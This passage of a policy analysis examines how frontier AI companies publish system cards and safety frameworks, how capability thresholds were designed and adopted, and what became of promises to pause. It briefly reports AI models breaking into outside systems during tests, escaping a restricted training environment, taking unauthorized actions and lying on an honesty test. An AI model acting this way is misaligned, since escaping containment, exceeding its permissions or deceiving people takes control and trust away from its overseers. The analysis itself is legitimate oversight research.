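It is less clear what the criticism achieved. Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card a week after Fortune's first article, but had promised a report before the article appeared. Its record over the rest of 2025 is more encouraging. It published the Gemini 3 Pro card in the same month as the model and wrote that the card included more essential information than earlier ones. It also published the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate document on severe risks such as help with weapons. Criticism may well have contributed, but European rules for general-purpose models had started to apply that August, which gave Google another reason to improve its documentation.

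xAI's Grok 4 card arrived in the same month as a full version of its safety framework, which was six months late under the Seoul commitments. The company may have been answering its critics or catching up on what it had promised. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, found that xAI had set itself a limit of answering fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests, but had not reported whether it met the limit. xAI's later record is mixed. It published a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, but when it launched Grok 4.5 in July, Forkast contrasted what the company "did not ship" with OpenAI's detailed card for GPT-5.6. A card for Grok 4.6 followed in August.

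OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. In May 2025, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with ongoing test results on subjects such as harmful content, attempts to get past safeguards, and false statements. The hub was at best a partial substitute for a card, because it did not focus on the dangerous capabilities that most worry safety researchers.

No company in these cases delayed a launch until its card was ready. By waiting, Google would have given up three weeks of leading the benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas releasing the model without a card brought it some bad press and a letter from politicians. There is no sign that any of the three companies lost customers over a missing card. Criticism may have sped up the release of overdue cards and improved subsequent ones, but it was too mild to change a launch date.

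Scrutiny may also fall on the wrong companies. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes a comment that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made after the Deep Think update. He saw "really bad incentives" if companies that do nothing get a free pass while those that disclose risks get scrutiny. A 200-page card gives reporters many more embarrassing findings to write about than a missing one. The scrutiny is appropriate, as Calvin said, but a company that compared the headlines might conclude that a short card is safer for its reputation.

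### Longer cards, lower transparency scores

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its leading model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and the companies could contest the results. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

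The fall overstates how much companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also added companies with low scores, such as xAI. In 2024 every company in the index wrote its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to write six of the 13 themselves, and those six companies scored about half as much on average as the other seven. Comparing the same companies over time removes the effect of adding new ones, but not the other problems.

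| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The small declines at Amazon, Anthropic and Google could easily result from stricter indicators. The declines at Meta and OpenAI are harder to attribute to that, and some details suggest they are real. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of behavior it restricted, but published no such report for Llama 4.

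Safety testing was only a small part of the index. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google's entry was Gemini 2.5, and the late publication of that model's card may explain why Google didn't earn this point. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

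Companies also gave different amounts of space to severe risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted about 31 pages in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, including 16 on frontier risks such as weapons and hacking. Meta's Llama 4 card came to about 14 pages when printed from the web, including one on such risks.

The index assessed models that were current in May 2025, before the longest cards appeared, so a new edition might show more disclosure about risks. But length is an imperfect measure of disclosure. Samadi (2026) argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that cards have become part of how companies publicly account for their models, even when the evidence most important to the release decision stays inside the company.

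Anthropic and OpenAI have kept up their reporting on dangerous capabilities or made it more thorough, except for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google and xAI have become less punctual in publishing their cards. Almost all companies now share little about how they build their models, and on average they disclosed less about their training data than about almost anything else.

Companies' reporting on safety tests held up better than their disclosure about training data. Legal and commercial risk explains this at least as well as the White House pledge, which covered safety tests but not training data. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give companies a strong reason to keep quiet about their data, and that companies may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. Reporting how well a model refuses to help with weapons carries less legal and commercial risk.

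The five large American companies in the table all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a high one. The top three, IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, sell mainly to other businesses. Most people who use a chatbot will never read its system card, but a business that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it.

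## How capability thresholds were designed and adopted

A system card reports what a model can do, but a company can publish alarming results and release the model anyway. Capability thresholds are meant to prevent this by committing the company to a response before it has the results. Companies had borrowed red-teaming from security and worked out staged release as they went. Threshold policies were designed more deliberately, by a small group of people largely outside the companies who then pitched them to developers.

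### One threshold, part by part

Anthropic's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the company calls CBRN-3, shows how such a policy works. METR reproduced the 2025 wording when it updated its comparison of companies' frameworks that December.

| Part | Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold |
|---|---|
| Ability | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
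| Test | Trials of how much the model helps novices, tasks in automating the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions |
| Safeguard | Stronger protection of the model's weights against theft, and defenses that make it hard to trick the model into helping |
| Response if the safeguard is missing | Anthropic delays the model's release, pauses work on more capable models, or both |

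Anthropic ran the tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The response comes from the company's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government about the first version of its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause.

The threshold requires two safeguards because users may get a dangerous model to help them cause harm, or thieves may copy its weights and remove its restrictions. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the original proposal for such policies, gives a separate response to each failure in a similar example. A developer that cannot stop users from getting help with a biological weapon must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can, and must not build further models with that ability until its security is good enough. The response to poor security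 is stricter because keeping a model off the market does little good if somebody can steal it.

The company has to use its judgment to apply the policy shown in the table, because no particular test score counts as helping "significantly". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

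### A design meant for copying

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal on September 26, 2023, a week after Anthropic published its policy. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic had developed the policy with METR, so Anthropic did not necessarily originate the idea, even though it published first. METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Karnofsky had also helped METR pitch the idea. He did not yet work for Anthropic but was married to its president, so the designers were not entirely independent of the first adopter.

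METR wanted each policy to cover five things: which test results would make it unsafe to go on, which protections would contain the danger, which tests the developer would run and when, what it would do if the protections were not ready, and how outsiders could check that it had kept its commitments.

The conditional form was meant to win support from people who disagreed about the risks of AI. In 2023 some people wanted to halt AI development and others thought it far too early to worry. METR argued that both groups could accept a promise to stop if tests found a specific danger, because development would stop if the worried people were right and continue if they were wrong. Karnofsky later called such promises "if-then commitments". METR acknowledged that the argument depends on good tests. The science was very new, and a test might miss a danger or raise constant false alarms.

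METR also hoped the policies would spread. It thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticize the policies, and that regulators could eventually draw on the methods and hire the people who had used them. Karnofsky has since explained that the promises could be useful without being ironclad, because a company that had publicly tied a safeguard to safety would be embarrassed to fall short of it. This is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation, except that the company writes the standard others will judge it by.

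Some readers worried that people would take the policies as a substitute for regulation. A month after publication, METR edited the page to clarify that it did not intend this and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Another objection was that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. METR answered with an escape clause that would let a developer continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. METR presumably intended this admission to be humiliating. The competitor clause was therefore part of the original design, not something companies invented later under commercial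 pressure.

### Three frameworks before the Seoul pledge

In the fall of 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies, including on "responsible capability scaling", before a summit at Bletchley Park in early November. Anthropic replied that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea, that it was adopting its own policy unilaterally, and that it would like all frontier developers to have one. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit.

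The British request cannot explain Anthropic's policy, which came first. Anthropic's work with METR is the best explanation for that one.

It is harder to explain why OpenAI adopted thresholds. It said in late October, shortly before the summit, that it was writing a policy on catastrophic risks, so the British request may well have sped up the work. But Anthropic's policy had been public for five weeks by then, and METR's team had already tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, so the company could have got the idea from either of them. The structure of OpenAI's framework counts somewhat against simple copying. Anthropic at first gave each model a single overall safety level, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated each kind of danger separately. By 2025 Anthropic's policy also had separate thresholds for different dangers, so Anthropic may also have borrowed from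 them.

The timing suggests that the summit was the main reason Google DeepMind adopted a framework. Google had not produced one in the eight months since Anthropic published its policy, or the five since OpenAI published its own. It then published one just before joining a pledge that required it. Imitation may also have contributed, since it would have been awkward for Google to arrive at the summit as the only one of the three companies without a framework.

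These explanations overlap, because the designers had been talking to more than companies. In its September proposal, METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and a footnote pointed to discussions of responsible scaling by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. By the time British officials asked companies for their policies, their own minister already knew of the idea. The request therefore put government pressure behind METR's idea, so METR's work and the government's request were probably not separate causes.

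### Who published after Seoul, and who did not

| By | Frameworks published | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge, May 2024 | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| End of 2024 | 5 | Naver, Magic |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 11 or 12 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) and perhaps Nvidia, whose framework appeared at about that time |
| December 2025 | 12 | Nvidia, if not already counted |

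The deadline clearly had an effect. Several companies that had published no framework in the eight months after Seoul published one in the week or so before the Paris summit. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025. Frameworks would probably have spread more gradually through imitation alone.

Every company on METR's list of published frameworks had also signed the Seoul commitments. This overlap does not by itself show that signing led companies to write frameworks, because companies willing to write a framework are also more willing to promise one. Magic, a small American company that builds coding models, published its policy in 2024 and signed the commitments afterward.

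Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published something by the deadline. The Midas Project applied a stricter test and found that most of the sixteen had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The project named Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not.

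Four companies joined the pledge after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI did not. MLex (2025) reported the new Chinese names when the British government updated its list on February 7, three days before the Paris summit opened. Three days was too short to produce a serious framework, but the two companies have had plenty of time since.

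Zhang and colleagues reported that eight of the twenty signatories had still not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones. METR's index identifies the eight:

- Mistral AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework.
- IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks.
- Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

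Whether IBM and Samsung belong among the omissions is partly a matter of definition. In an earlier edition of its comparison, METR (2025) described their texts as "similar documents" published in response to Seoul, so a generous count would be fourteen out of twenty. The omissions also differ in importance. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, whereas Mistral and Zhipu were still releasing some of the strongest models outside the big American companies.

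The count does not seem to have risen in 2026. In evidence collected up to June 3, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai and told Mistral to publish one. There is no sign that any of the other six has published one since. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers to writing a safety framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

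According to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterward. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a template for company frameworks, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The if-then structure has therefore reached China, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, had not published frameworks of their own by June 2026.

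A company can also act in this way without a framework. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai planned to use the time for testing and stronger controls. The company was responding to a specific ability, much as METR had proposed. But it had published no threshold, so outsiders could not predict the delay and cannot easily say whether two weeks was enough.

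### Where the texts agree

METR's December 2025 comparison covers all twelve frameworks and records which of nine elements each contains.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
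| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Companies agree most on elements that commit them to little, such as a process for revising their own policies. Fewer accept conditions for halting development, which could be far more expensive. Three of the twelve, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, have no capability thresholds in METR's sense, although these thresholds are the core of the original design. They may still satisfy the Seoul text, which calls for risk thresholds but does not require tying them to particular capabilities. METR recorded only whether a policy contained each element, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure.

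The frameworks also cover mostly the same risks. According to METR's list, all of the twelve frameworks except Cohere's cover chemical or biological weapons in some form. About half cover AI that speeds up AI research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority also cover risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation.

METR's influence is less obvious in this choice of subjects than in the frameworks' structure. Its 2023 proposal used biological weapons as an example, along with AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to new challenges. Only Magic lists that second danger by name, though several others cover loss of control or autonomy more broadly. The White House pledge had already named biological, chemical and hacking risks, so it may have shaped what the frameworks cover as much as METR did.

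Some companies' thresholds are worded similarly enough to suggest copying. Microsoft's highest level for weapons applies when a model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat". OpenAI's highest level uses the same words, followed by "vector", and the phrase was already in its 2023 version. Microsoft also sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, as OpenAI originally did. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it could easily have borrowed from it. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" also resembles Google DeepMind's earlier "Critical Capability Levels".

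Outside organizations also account for some of the similarity. Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, said his organization co-wrote the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). METR's comparison of the first three frameworks came out in August 2024, about five months before the rush of new ones, and would have been a convenient guide for anyone drafting another. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy freely. It draws mainly on the European code of practice, which appeared in July 2025, so it cannot have shaped the first twelve frameworks.

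### Where they differ

Companies can use similar words but commit to different things, especially when they choose different baselines. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI, and its baseline, like OpenAI's, doesn't change when a rival releases a dangerous model.

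Meta's framework has three levels, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes as moderate (release the model), high (do not release it) and critical (stop development). A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta has described and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Taken literally, "uniquely" would exclude Meta's model once another company had released one that could do the same. The word could therefore work a little like a competitor clause, although it looks like a technical detail in the definition of the danger.

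Companies also disagree about whether thresholds should be numerical. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds give "important flexibility" while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Scores are easier for outsiders to check, but a model can do well on a benchmark without being much use to a terrorist, or do badly because the testers asked the wrong questions. A qualitative threshold avoids that problem by leaving more to the company's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the commitments so vague overall that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterward whether it had kept its word.

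A capability threshold is the kind of clear line that Schelling thought a tacit norm needs. But each company has set its own, so companies can agree that everyone should have a threshold without agreeing on when any of them should stop.

### Frameworks written to meet a deadline

Some, but not all, of the companies that wrote frameworks because Seoul required it produced thinner ones. In a tally of METR's comparison, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all nine elements, as do those of Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and Nvidia's five each, and Cohere's four.

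The early adopters' perfect scores are less informative than the later companies' scores, because METR originally drew its list of elements from the early adopters' three frameworks. Among the later companies, Meta and Microsoft had large policy staffs, and G42 had SaferAI's help. The pledge led companies with enough staff or outside help to write fairly complete documents, while other companies wrote sketchier ones.

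xAI's delay is harder to explain by staffing. According to Gallagher, the draft it published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, so xAI met the deadline in little more than form. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the fuller version to August 20. xAI did not finish its framework on time even though Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years and his company had signed the pledge at the start.

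The August version was more exact than most of its rivals in one respect. xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders could therefore see that a coding model released a week later, which lied 71.9% of the time, exceeded the limit. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A vaguer threshold would probably have spared xAI the embarrassment, so other companies have a reason to keep theirs vague.

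Other parts of the document were looser. It describes the thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and METR found that it contained no conditions for halting development, no schedule for testing and no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities.

Companies have continued to rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the last five starting with version 3.0 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller texts as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. For xAI, it still found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision whether to release the model.

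## What happened to the promise to pause

METR compared twelve frameworks, and eight of them set conditions for halting the development of a model. A company that stops can lose its lead, so once this promise applied, companies had more reason to abandon it than any other in the frameworks.

### How firm the promise was

Anthropic made the best-known promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) quotes the company's description of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached Critical, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. Read literally, the wording that Fortune (2026) quoted let OpenAI resume once it had specified the standards its safeguards would have to meet, even if the safeguards were not yet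 in place.

METR's original design had an escape clause for developers whose rivals raced ahead. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a much narrower one. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world.

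Many people still took the promise as binding. Firstpost wrote that the old policy had required Anthropic to pause or delay training if its models outgrew its safety controls, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described it as a commitment. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, disagreed, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar promises. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment.

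Which reading was right depends on the year. For the first year, the exception was so narrow that it was natural to read the promise as binding. From late 2024, the promise was conditional in the most likely situation, where a rival had weaker safeguards, although Williams and Freund note that this condition was in a footnote.

### When Anthropic reached a threshold

Anthropic first had to act on a threshold in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It launched the model with safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It ran classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's weights.

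Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have protected its models this well against misuse without a policy very like the one it had. Developing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and cloud companies that sold the model had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared, publicly announced goal. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, but he wrote this while arguing to replace the old policy, so he had little reason to exaggerate its benefits. He was not sure that the result justified the effort.

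The policy had a more mixed effect on security. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that on May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, the company narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It extended an exclusion that had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeated the filters was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

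That argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic relaxed the security requirement just before it had to meet it. According to Karnofsky, some people had thought the standard meant that even technical employees with authorized access could not steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic did strengthen its defenses against misuse.

The threshold did not force Anthropic to pause, because the company got the amended safeguards ready in time. Anthropic later described the costs as reasonable. The episode is good evidence that a unilateral policy can make a company do difficult work, but it does not show whether the company would have paused if it had not finished that work.

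### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI came closer to a real pause in the summer of 2026. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Some experts asked whether OpenAI had already passed its own Critical level without acting on it. OpenAI said it had rated its models up to then, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High, one level below Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
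|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools until it had safer arrangements, and paused some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model, and paused work on it that did not meet new security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
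| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release |

The pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the company's models for dangerous behavior added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

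OpenAI's own documents confirm that it held back a large training run, but not that a Critical rating came first. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing. OpenAI wrote that day only that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold, and it had been equally cautious in its August 7 announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the formal rating four days after the large run had restarted.

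By then there was strong evidence that Astra was Critical. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In tests by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer running it.

The break-in explains the two-week pause better than the threshold does, since OpenAI said it paused in response to the break-in and stressed that Astra had played no part in it. The threshold had a clearer effect on Astra. After August 7, OpenAI monitored every use of the model with tools and stopped any work on it that did not meet the new rules. But it continued smaller-scale training, so it never fully halted development.

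Anthropic's conduct that summer also suggests that accidents mattered more than written promises. It had dropped its own promise to pause in February. In mid-August, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some work anyway. After three incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, according to OODAloop. In Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where its models train. Both companies partly paused after their models had caused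 trouble outside the company, though only one had a promise to pause.

OpenAI paused again in September, also after an accident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked this pause to an internal research model that found a gap in the company's network filters and escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20.

### Two disputed launches

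In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework by launching without safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developers' work. On the group's reading, a High rating required these as well as safeguards against malicious users.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its internal experts' assessments that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it said it was confident that it had complied. The distinction makes some sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But OpenAI relied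 on indirect tests of autonomy, and it interpreted the ambiguous sentence in the way that allowed the launch. It could have avoided much of the dispute by clarifying the framework before it had a model to release.

xAI had less room for interpretation because it had published a number. Grok Code Fast 1 was the coding model that exceeded xAI's limit on lying. The company's reply, that the limit did not apply to coding models, is not absurd, since programmers rarely ask such a tool for its opinions. They do rely on it to report truthfully whether its code works, however, and a limit protects nobody if a company can exempt a model that exceeds it.

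Neither company delayed its launch. Outsiders could challenge each company only because it had published a rule, and the company then decided what the rule meant.

### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a company do less if its rivals do less. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found wording of this kind in six companies' frameworks.

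| Company | First included | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, widened October 2024 | If a rival lacks equivalent measures, "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Some measures work only if "all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" |
| Meta | February 2025 | Counts what its model would "uniquely enable" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Compares its model with existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models" |
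| Amazon | February 2025 | Counts help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | If a rival lacks comparable safeguards, could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI said directly that they might lower their safeguards because a rival had weaker ones. Google DeepMind came close in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the milder wording in the table. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead define danger by comparison with other models, so theirs may not count as dangerous if a rival's already offers the same help.

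OpenAI set the strictest conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could then relax its own only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

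The case for such clauses is that a strict safeguard achieves little if a terrorist can use another company's model. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when this is true. Anthropic was unsure whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's model and its safeguards. A terrorist may also have heard only of the more famous model, or may get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone. Other harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly guarded model, so a second such model adds to the harm even if the first is already available.

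Williams and colleagues also worry about gradual erosion. Each company could correctly judge that its own small reduction in safety measures adds little risk, even though the reductions together add a lot. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

A competitor clause might still deter rivals from dropping a practice, because they would know in advance how the company will respond. But if Karnofsky is right that several companies would be delighted to see Anthropic slow down, the clause would let Anthropic abandon its promise without putting any pressure on those companies.

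Anthropic replaced its policy and changed the general rule without ever having used the clause that allowed an exception. In February 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026.

| Before | Version 3.0 |
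|---|---|
| Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place | No general promise to pause |
| Protection against theft by state-backed attackers was a requirement for more dangerous models | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
| Once a model could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic, the company would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | This threshold is gone, and the remaining one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
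| Nuclear and radiological weapons were among the listed dangers | They are no longer listed, but sabotage by AI models is |

Anthropic's main change was to separate what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Most of the expensive future safeguards became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic did not reduce any safeguards already in use, and it promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

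An appendix kept part of the promise to pause. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could speed up AI research that much, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and its own protection is weaker. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if others were lax, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others are strict or it has a clear lead.

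Both conditions will be hard to confirm because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Karnofsky himself expected this part of the policy to do little good or harm and saw it more as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, such as keeping central records of all important AI development work and searching them for suspicious behavior by people or models. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models pose significantly greater risks than the public ones.

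The reports could reveal more than a system card, which usually appears when a company has already decided to launch. But the policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model above the very high research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic selects the reviewer, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Employees can read the full version and object if the public one leaves out too much.

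### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Anthropic publicly explained that it faced a collective action problem. It said that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that Washington had become less interested in regulation and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

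Karnofsky, who had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, gave a more unusual reason. He said the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or limiting the models to very few uses. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore seriously damage Anthropic's business, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before the company had to make harder ones.

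This is the strongest argument for the new policy, and it reveals a weakness in capability thresholds generally. A company that commits to a response in advance still runs and interprets the tests itself. The more a positive result would hurt the company, the more reason it has to interpret the result as negative.

Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky answered that outside review was still experimental and that few organizations had both the expertise and enough independence from Anthropic. The company was already testing outside review, and committing to it at a later threshold would give both Anthropic and potential reviewers a reason to prepare. That explains why Anthropic did not require outside review immediately, but it is less clear why the company had to give up the promise to pause before it knew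 whether outside review would work.

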